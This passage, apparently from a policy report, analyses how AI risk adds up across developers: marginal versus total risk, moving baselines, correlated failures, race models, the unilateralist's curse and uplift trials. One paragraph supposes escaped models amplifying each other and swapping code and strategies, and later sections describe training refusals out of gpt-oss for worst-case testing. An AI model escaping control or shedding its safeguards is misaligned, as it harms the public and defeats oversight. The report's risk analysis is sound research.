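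The Shapley value has its own weaknesses as a guide to safety. If ten developers release identical models with a joint risk of 1%, each developer's share is 0.1%, and with a hundred developers it is 0.01%. A limit on each developer's share would therefore become easier to meet as more developers joined, even though the total risk stayed the same. The method also requires an estimate of R for every possible combination of models. Ten models have 1,024 combinations, hardly any of which have ever existed on their own.

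The Shapley value also does not measure what a developer can achieve alone. Suppose two developers have models that are perfect substitutes, and one of them can either withdraw its model or use the same money to cut some other risk by 0.2 percentage points. Under the Shapley value, withdrawal counts as a 0.5-point reduction, but the risk would not fall at all unless the rival withdrew too. For a developer acting alone, marginal risk is therefore the right measure, and the 0.2-point cut is the better choice. If the two developers can decide together, withdrawing both models is better because it removes a full point, or 0.5 for each developer.

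### Complements

Models are complements if an attacker can do more with both than with either. A capable, well-guarded model might solve the difficult but harmless-looking parts of a task, while a weaker model without safeguards does the parts that the first refuses. In the two-developer example, each model creates a 1% risk alone, and together they create 5%. Each model's marginal risk is therefore 4%. These add up to 8%, more than the total, because both include the 3% risk that exists only when both models are available. The Shapley value assigns 2.5% to each.

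In this situation, a comparison that includes competitors' models is more cautious than a test of one model by itself, which finds 1% and misses the combination. But the developer must also repeat the comparison over time. The first model added 1% when it came out, and its marginal risk rose to 4% when the second appeared, although its developer had changed nothing. A developer that assessed its model only before release would miss that rise.

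### Ten releases against a moving baseline

The three relations between models describe a single moment, but a moving baseline adds a problem over time. If the current risk is 1% and each of ten successive releases raises it by a tenth of its level at that point, the risk grows to about 2.6% (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6).

| After release | Risk | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting point |
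|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.33% | 10% | 33% |
| 8 | 2.14% | 10% | 114% |
| 10 | 2.59% | 10% | 159% |

Suppose a rule demands stronger safeguards when a release raises risk by at least 25%. The rule never applies if the developer compares each model with the previous one, but it applies from the third release onward if the developer compares each model with the starting point. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern, and Williams and colleagues and Ziosi and colleagues both compare it to a frog that fails to notice slowly heating water.

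Measurement error makes the pattern harder to detect. If a test can only pick up changes of 20% or more, ten evaluators in a row could honestly report no significant increase. Splitting the same increase across more releases also makes it harder to detect. Twenty releases that each raise the risk by 4.9% end at the same 2.6 times the original level, but each step is about half as large.

Different companies might also measure their releases against different baselines. If one reports a 10% increase since last month and another reports a 60% increase since 2023, nobody can add the two figures. Ziosi and colleagues think the lack of a shared baseline may make the undetected rise in risk worse and create a false sense of safety.

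The risk multiplies by 2.6 only if each release adds its own 10%. If the ten models are perfect substitutes, the first adds its 10% and the others add nothing, as the moving baseline correctly shows. Better defences could also lower the risk between releases. Even if the ten releases did compound, a fixed baseline would show a 159% increase for an eleventh, much weaker model that added no risk.

### When a comparison with a competitor holds

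A developer that lowers its safeguards because a rival's are weaker is in effect claiming that the two models are perfect substitutes. Williams and colleagues list conditions under which this would be true for misuse, assuming the two models are equally capable. They don't present the list as complete.

| Condition | Why it might fail | Verdict of Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers know about the rival's riskier model | Information about its dangerous abilities may not be public | Questionable |
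| Attackers can switch to it with little friction | Switching is probably cheap in most cases, but an open model may need more computing power or be harder to set up than a closed service | Questionable |
| Attackers gain nothing from using both | Models with different strengths may allow more harmful results in combination | Unlikely to hold |

These verdicts rest mostly on reasoning, though Williams and colleagues cite an earlier study on combining models. A small calculation shows how much attackers' awareness of a model and the difficulty of switching to it could matter. Suppose there are 100 attackers, each with a 10% chance of success if a model helps without restrictions and a 1% chance otherwise. A rival releases a model without safeguards, but only 40 of the attackers know about it and can use it. The expected number of successes is 4 from that group and 0.6 from the rest, or 4.6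 in total. If a famous company then removes the safeguards from its equally capable model, which all 100 attackers already use, the expected number rises to 10.

If 90 of the 100 had already been using the rival's model, the rise would be from 9.1 to 10. The company's safeguards become pointless only when everyone who wants to cause harm has an alternative. A company that wants to rely on a competitor's weaker safeguards therefore needs to estimate how many attackers have actually switched to the competitor's model, which it cannot learn by comparing the two models' abilities.

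The rival's model must also remain available. A closed rival can add safeguards or withdraw its model a month later, and the company that relaxed its own safeguards would then have the weakest ones. This is much less of a worry with open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

Accidents add up differently, because the people at risk are ordinary users who aren't looking for the most dangerous model. Suppose a well-guarded chatbot leads to 0.5 serious injuries a year per million users, and a badly guarded one leads to 2. If a rival has 10 million users on a badly guarded chatbot and the leading company has 100 million on a well-guarded one, the total is 70 injuries a year. If the leader lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, the total rises to 220. The leader's decision adds 150 injuries a year, and the rival's poor safeguards do not reduce that number.

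A leader might object that strict safeguards drive users to the rival. If 30 million users moved, there would be 115 injuries, which is more than the 70 if nobody moved but far fewer than the 220 if the leader dropped its safeguards. On these assumptions, keeping the safeguards leads to fewer injuries than dropping them unless all of the leader's users leave. Williams and colleagues think that structural risks, which arise when AI changes the institutions and incentives around it, might also grow with the number of risky models in use.

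Williams and colleagues consider the claim that adding risky models leaves total risk unchanged least plausible for loss of control. If one risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, two could roughly double it, assuming the risks are independent. They suggest that models that escaped control might also amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies. This would make the models complements, with a combined risk greater than the sum of their separate risks. No data yet support these possibilities, and the assumption of independence is debatable.

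### Whether more developers multiply the risk

David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher who has worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, rejects marginal risk as a basis for decisions about developing AI. In *Inkhaven*, a list of ideas for daily blogging in April 2026, he announced a post called "Marginal risk is BS". He counts three to ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts, and argues that each one's marginal risk should therefore be only three to ten times smaller than the total. He doubts that a tenth of an unacceptable chance of human extinction is acceptable.

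Krueger also argues that having several developers multiplies the rate at which risk rises. If ten companies each raise it by 1% in a month, the monthly increase is about 10%. Over a year, this would multiply the risk by 3.3, whereas a single company would add about 13%. Any developer can make its latest increase look smaller by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. Krueger says a limit on the rate of increase would make more sense for a developer working alone, but he hasn't seen anybody propose one.

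He compares the practice with research on dangerous pathogens. In his example, a laboratory with poor security has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and learns that another laboratory is equally careless. Over a year, one such laboratory creates a risk of 11% and two create a risk of 21%, so the second laboratory's carelessness hardly changes the risk that the first one adds. For hazards of this kind, an honest calculation of marginal risk already shows that the laboratory is too dangerous, so the analogy is mainly an objection to treating the two laboratories as substitutes.

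A commenter replied that dividing the total risk by the number of developers can badly overestimate marginal risk. In the commenter's example, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence capable of killing everyone, and each has only a 10% chance of making its system safe enough by the time it is built. The first developer to build one decides the outcome, because a safe system would prevent dangerous ones from arising later. The table gives the results, with an added row for a single developer under the same assumptions.

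| Developers | Chance that at least one builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the latest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. Almost all the danger comes from the first developer. The commenter still called the scenario terrible, and agreed that the calculation leaves out possible coordination and the greater chance that somebody breaks an agreement when more parties are involved.

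Krueger accepted that his division was too simple. When the risk is large, several developers may each be enough to cause the disaster, so removing one changes little. When the risk is small, his division works well. Three independent developers at 1% each create a total risk of 2.97%, and each one's marginal risk is 0.98%, almost exactly a third of the total. His division also gives the correct Shapley value in the commenter's example, 29.76 points per developer. The two men were measuring different things, since one developer could prevent 2.88 points by stopping and all three could prevent 89.28 by stopping together.

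Another commenter objected that people who build advanced AI justify it by their belief that their participation improves the odds, not by saying that they add little danger. The first commenter's assumptions can accommodate this. If the third developer had a 50% chance of making its system safe, and the other two still had 10%, the chance of catastrophe with three developers would be about 76%, ten points lower than with two. The third developer would need at least a 19% chance to avoid increasing the danger. Anthropic makes this kind of argument when it claims that the world is safer with it at the frontier. Its claim depends on Anthropic being considerably more careful than its rivals, on early success protecting everyone, and on its presence not making the others hurry.

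Krueger replied that he was objecting to accepting marginal risk as an institutional standard, not to any person's reason for working on AI. He added that if a single project carried an 80% risk of extinction, its developers would probably not want to proceed. The problem would then resemble a stag hunt, in which everyone prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do.

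### Failures that happen together

Krueger also pointed out that the developers' risks are correlated, because they all build AI with similar technology. If ten developers each have a 1% risk of failure and can only fail together, the chance of at least one failure is 1%, compared with 9.6% if their risks are independent. If half of each developer's risk comes from a shared cause and half from independent causes, that chance is about 5.4%.

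Correlation doesn't change the average number of failures, which is 0.1 in all these examples, but it makes failures more likely to happen together. This lowers the total risk of a catastrophe that a single failure could cause, but raises the risk of damage that society can absorb unless many systems fail at once, since the chance that all ten fail together goes from practically zero to 1%. A shared cause also makes each developer's marginal risk very small, as with perfect substitutes, because if the technology is unsafe for everyone, one developer's withdrawal barely reduces the total risk.

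Researchers have measured correlation between models' ordinary mistakes, which differs from correlation between catastrophes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models in the smaller group both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger group the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and used different architectures.

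The same study simulated twenty firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for one job. If every firm ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of the agreement between firms is legitimate, since unsuitable applicants should do badly everywhere, but the difference gives an idea of how much protection twenty separate decisions can lose when they are correlated. Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as judge overrates weaker models, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. A developer that relies on a rival's model to check its own could have the same problem.

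Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging agreement between models, because some wrong answers are tempting to anybody. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that conclusions about excessive agreement can change drastically depending on how independence is defined and which models and questions are studied. This objection applies strongly to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no flaw except not knowing the outcomes.

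Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter standard. They asked 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, five times each, and estimated how tempting each wrong answer was from the answers of the models outside the pair they were comparing. Average agreement on errors was still above zero, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means the maximum.

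To find out which pairs of models fail differently, Tieman and Markou compressed the models' written answers to unrelated open questions. Two texts with shared patterns take up less space when compressed together. Roughly the fifth of pairs that differed most on this measure, after a correction for the characters they used, scored 0.086 for shared errors, while the most similar pairs scored 0.167. Differences in the meaning of the answers showed almost no such gap, with scores of 0.139 and 0.141 at the two ends. Some diversity between models is therefore real and measurable, but models from different companies don't necessarily have it.

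None of these experiments tests whether the same attack would defeat different developers' safeguards, or whether their models would escape control for the same reason. The experiments weaken the assumption that failures are independent, but they do not provide a figure to use in its place when calculating total risk.

Insurers have reason to care about such links because a single event could produce claims from many customers at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes a single point of failure, such as a tool that many companies depend on, from a correlated loss, in which the same outside event harms separate companies. Its example of the latter is a court ruling that expands liability for AI developers and their customers. It also treats interactions across the wider population of AI agents as a source of losses.

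It also gives reasons not to exaggerate the danger from any one provider. Providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications keep a backup with another provider. This protection could grow if those companies spread their work across many open-source models, or shrink if they settled on one. Spreading work across more models would make simultaneous failure less likely, but each additional capable model can also add an independent hazard.

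## Models of competition and unilateral release

Marginal risk calculations assume that if one developer withdrew, the others would carry on as before. But competitors react to each other, so the calculations miss any risk that a new rival adds by making the leaders test less and release sooner.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI:

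1. Each team has an ability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first and wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Each losing team gets 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

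Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Suppose that nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is that its AI becomes ε more likely to cause a disaster, which matters only in the 1/n of cases where it wins against the other n − 1 teams. Gain and cost balance at

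s = μ / (e × n)

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and three teams choose 1/3. The third team's arrival raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

The usual way to calculate the third team's marginal risk is to remove it and hold the other two teams' safety levels at 1/3. One of those two then wins, and the chance of disaster is still 67%. The third team's marginal risk is zero, even though its arrival raised the chance of disaster by 17 percentage points.

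The table shows the chance of disaster for μ = 2, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. The researchers were surprised to find that more information about the teams' capabilities also raises the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety, and a leader that knows the runner-up is close has a reason to cut corners.

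Adding teams can make the race safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that each team chooses its safety level once, that taking precautions always slows a team down, and that only the winner's precautions matter. If losing teams could also cause disasters, adding teams would increase the risk even if no team changed its behaviour.

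### Later models of racing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching their goal has negative expected value. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win, according to an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

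Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how large the effect could be under one scenario. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Faster research leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate, and a catastrophe at one company ruins them all. Each company counts only the part of the danger that falls on itself, but keeps the commercial advantage of arriving early. Gan scales the danger so that, at any given research speed, the industry's total doesn't depend on the number of companies, so any extra risk when a company joins comes only from changes in behaviour.

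| Companies | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of competition so that three companies would spend 50%. The levels are therefore assumptions, and the useful result is the change in risk. If three racing companies faced a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule would lower it by 21 points, compared with 69 in the table.

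If all three companies used 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, because they would also race faster.

Gan also tests what one company can achieve alone. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The result supports Anthropic's argument that pausing alone accomplishes much less than pausing together, but an 18-point drop is still substantial.

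Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by one firm, finding that rivals should slow down if it can convincingly commit to a safer pace. In Gan's model, rivals' response to a small slowdown depends on how the prize for leading compares with what each company would be worth without winning. With three companies, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times that value and speed up if it is less. With four companies, the prize must be more than eight times that value for rivals to slow down.

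In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to the opponent's previous choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This suggests that developers just behind the frontier may feel the most pressure to develop unsafely, although a laboratory game is weak evidence of how companies with boards, lawyers and regulators behave.

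Competition can also make firms too slow to release products. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a possibly unsafe product now or test it first. A firm that releases early gains market share, which can cause a race to the bottom. But early release also shows the other firm whether the technology is safe, so each may wait for its rival to take the risk. Choi and colleagues find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike, because a head start is most valuable when both products turn out to be safe. They assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, which a developer cannot do with an open-weight model.

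### The unilateralist's curse

Harmful releases can happen even if no developer is racing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which everyone wants only the common good and any member can take a step that affects them all. Each member estimates the value of the step, with random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic member in effect decides for the group, so the group acts too often. If the step is actually harmful and each of N members independently has a probability p of judging it good, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

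Suppose ten developers have similar models, and publishing any of them would do more harm than good. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a release safe, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With twenty developers, it is about 88%. If all ten developers relied on the same test, the chance would stay at 10%.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse is worse when nobody can undo the action. Developers cannot undo the release of an open-weight model, because they cannot delete the copies on other people's machines. A developer that mistakenly withholds a model can still release it later, so as developers keep reconsidering, they correct mistaken refusals while mistaken releases remain.

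After the first wrongful release, the other nine developers can truthfully say that publishing their models would add little. Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example of similar reasoning. In 1859 Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

To counter the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who could each act alone should make themselves less likely to do so. They could share their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit when more others could act, or accept a majority vote. In 1974, American microbiologists similarly stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines, which they did at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Giving every developer a veto would make the group act too rarely, because the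 most pessimistic member would decide.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the result applies only to people who act naively on their own judgement. A more careful person would reason that their decision matters only if nobody else acts, and that the others' inaction suggests the step is harmful. The essay gives an example with fifteen people who each judge correctly 75% of the time whether a paper should be published. In equilibrium, someone who thinks publication is good publishes with a probability of only about 15%. If the paper is harmful, the chance that somebody publishes it is then about 43%, compared with 99% if everyone followed their own judgement. A majority vote would publish it only about 2% of the time, so deciding together works much better than careful individual reasoning. Developers have less reason to defer to each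 other than the altruists in these examples, because they may profit from a release.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* raises a different objection, that unilateral action has often been good for the world. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and suggest that the curse may have offset an excessive deference to authority. This history is a good reason not to suppress every disputed release, but the argument is weaker for a model that could help cause a catastrophe, because one bad release could outweigh many good ones.

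Gan gives an argument for openness. If every company published its findings about capabilities at once, no company could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Gan notes that real releases come late, that companies keep some research private and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. Gan's model covers only the danger from misaligned AI, so it leaves out the harm attackers could do with what companies publish.

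### Safety as a selling point

Competition could also make developers safer if customers, employees or regulators reward the safest one, an idea known as a race to the top. This contradicts Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that safety always slows developers down.

Suppose we change their model so that a team's score is c − k × s, where k is the cost of safety after counting the business it attracts. If nobody knows any team's ability, the equilibrium safety level becomes s = μ / (k × e × n). For three teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, halving k from 1 to 1/2 doubles the safety level to 2/3 and lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 33%. If safety attracts more business than it costs, every team chooses complete safety.

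Whether this happens depends on who bears the harm and whether buyers can tell which systems are safer. A bank has good reason to pay for an AI system that doesn't leak its data, but much less reason to pay extra for one that is harder for strangers to use in a biological attack. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that firms have less incentive to prevent harms that are delayed or difficult to trace. Making developers pay for harm to third parties would strengthen their incentive to prevent it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise lists liability and the benefits of reliable systems among the reasons competition doesn't always reduce safety.

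### Conditional promises

A developer that will not slow down alone may slow down if its rival does too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when such an arrangement holds without government enforcement. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety knowledge.

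Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and derive two cutoffs for it, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own progress, β is the rate at which its profit shrinks with its rival's progress, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the maximum development speed. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

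- **Below 0.5:** only racing is stable, because each firm does better by racing whatever the other does.
- **Between 0.5 and 1:** racing and pacing are both stable. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.
- **Above 1:** pacing is stable and racing is not, since a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In the middle range, each firm can promise to pace as long as the other does and to race forever if the other stops. The threat is credible because racing is also stable. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster and when firms are more patient.

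The promise also depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. A firm that can keep a new model secret until release can build a lead before its rival responds. In much of the middle range, pacing is then stable only if the delay between development and release is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information increases danger, but their teams choose a safety level once, so they can use information only to decide when to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, so they can also use information to punish cheating.

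Real developers have made conditional promises. Anthropic, for example, promises in Appendix A to match careful rivals. OpenAI promises in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a project that shares its values if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, discusses a more direct arrangement, in which companies agree to pause when a model crosses a safety threshold, but warns that fear of antitrust law may deter even beneficial cooperation.

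Fudenberg and Koh's results apply to two firms that face the same risk and know how large it is. With five or ten developers, one defector could end the arrangement for all. Developers also disagree about the risk, and a firm that thinks the risk is low has little reason to keep its promise. Neither Fudenberg and Koh's model nor the two-player model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lets firms invest in safety, so neither can show whether safety spending by one firm would encourage or discourage spending by the other.

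### Fewer developers

If more developers make the race more dangerous, one remedy is to have fewer of them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but when there are few enough firms it also lowers the risk, because firms spend some of the added resources on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

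A market with one or two firms has its own dangers. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that a fault in one widely used model could disrupt finance, healthcare and other critical sectors at once, and that concentration gives a few companies great power over AI development. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' concern that government intervention to slow development could mainly protect established firms' profits.

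In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a team with no competitors would choose complete safety because it has nobody to beat. The model also assumes that a working AI does no harm, whoever controls it. If a single winner might abuse its power, having fewer teams could lower the chance of an accident and still leave people worse off.

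## Experiments that compare a model with a baseline

Formal models show how risk could add up across developers, but they don't measure how much any real AI model helps an attacker. Researchers try to measure this by comparing an AI model with a baseline, such as a rival's model or internet access without AI. The choice of baseline largely determines whether the result is informative about total risk.

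### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the parameters of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Safety training makes the released versions refuse many dangerous requests, but anyone who has the parameters can train that behaviour away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tested how capable a determined attacker could make the larger model in biology and cybersecurity. Acting as a skilled group with millions of dollars' worth of computing power, they trained the model to stop refusing, and then to perform as well as possible in those two fields. They kept the modified versions private.

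They compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. They also compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models that were already available.

The modified gpt-oss did no better than o3 in cybersecurity and did worse on almost every biology test. It was generally the strongest of the open models in biology, but not by much. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran further tests for OpenAI and found that the modified model scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's.

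OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group found that even the modified model did not reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity. This finding compares the model with a fixed baseline, since OpenAI defines High in biology by what a model adds to the tools of 2021. OpenAI also concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance what open models could do in biology, which compares the model with a moving baseline. Wallace and colleagues say that their findings contributed to the decision to release.

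The baseline changed during OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. OpenAI first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which SecureBio treated as the most capable open model available. After Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that they had roughly caught up with the modified gpt-oss. The marginal risk of gpt-oss therefore fell within weeks, although the model was no safer.

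Wallace and colleagues did not train the rival models to misbehave as they did gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become. This strengthens their main finding, because the true gap between gpt-oss and its rivals was probably smaller than the one they measured. But it also suggests a higher total risk, since the open models already in circulation were probably more dangerous than their scores indicated.

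The comparison with o3 has a different weakness. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what attackers might get by evading its safeguards. But OpenAI can strengthen those safeguards or close an attacker's account, and it can do neither with gpt-oss, so a closed model may be much less useful to an attacker than an open model with the same test scores.

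### What happens when other developers repeat the comparison

If every later developer compared its model only with other open models, each could accurately report a small increase in risk while the total kept rising. OpenAI's fixed threshold would eventually stop such a series of releases if every developer applied it. Wallace and colleagues warn about this gradual increase and say that developers of open-weight models should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

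In November 2026 Reflection AI released Beam, its first open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the company applied "a marginal risk framework" to make sure that the release added no risk beyond what already existed. The company compared Beam with twelve open models in biology, including gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had released gpt-oss partly because other open models were nearly as capable, and fifteen months later gpt-oss was part of Reflection AI's baseline.

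Reflection AI rated Beam "Limited", its label for a model that neither materially shifts the balance between attackers and defenders nor materially expands the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The definition doesn't include a fixed level of ability. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of the thirteen models and 0.3 points above the next best.

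The same test gives a very different result when the baseline is human experts. SecureBio, which developed the test, reports that a score of 31% is better than the median expert biologist's on questions matched to their own field. All thirteen models scored at least 48.3%. The test measures knowledge and not the ability to carry out laboratory work, so these scores don't show that an attack has become easier. If they did, comparing open models only with each other would miss nearly all of the change.

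Beam came eighth on two tests of general biology and eleventh on two tests of multi-step tasks with software tools. Its refusals suggest that Reflection AI ran these tests with the model's safety training intact, which would make them less demanding than OpenAI's. For some of the tests, the company used a jury of three rival models as graders, all of which were also in the comparison. Kim and colleagues found that a model tends to accept wrong answers that it would also have given, which is a reason to treat those scores with care.

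Models with equal test scores may not pose equal risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only difference between models, although one model may be easier to run or modify than another. Reflection AI says that Beam needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models of its class. If that lets more people use Beam, it could raise total risk without scoring higher than its rivals on any test.

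### Trials with human participants

Test scores show what a model knows, but an attacker has to get that knowledge out of the model and act on it. Researchers study whether people can do this with human uplift trials, which usually assign people at random to work with or without AI and compare their results. "Uplift" is the change in people's performance caused by AI access. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

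Early trials found little difference between people who used a language model and people who did not. In a study RAND published in 2024, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. There was no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The study used models from summer 2023 and, like most public studies of that period, tested planning on paper.

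Companies' own trials in 2025 were small but more worrying. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found notable uplift in tasks related to acquiring biological weapons when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

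#### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on laboratory work, which took place in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They provided a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training and a short course on using AI.

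The control group could use the internet, but the researchers blocked all AI tools they knew of. The other group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. The researchers judged success by whether a participant completed the three central tasks.

In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the control group. AI users did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also generally got further through the procedures, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely,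 to 2.62.

The trial cannot rule out an important effect. Before it began, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. They calculate that, because the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that warned of risk creep, was one of the trial's two funders. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

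#### The computer-based trial

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from Scale AI and SecureBio, found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Their 57 participants were biology novices who answered difficult questions or solved longer problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. The control group searched the web without AI. The other group could use models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and check one against another.

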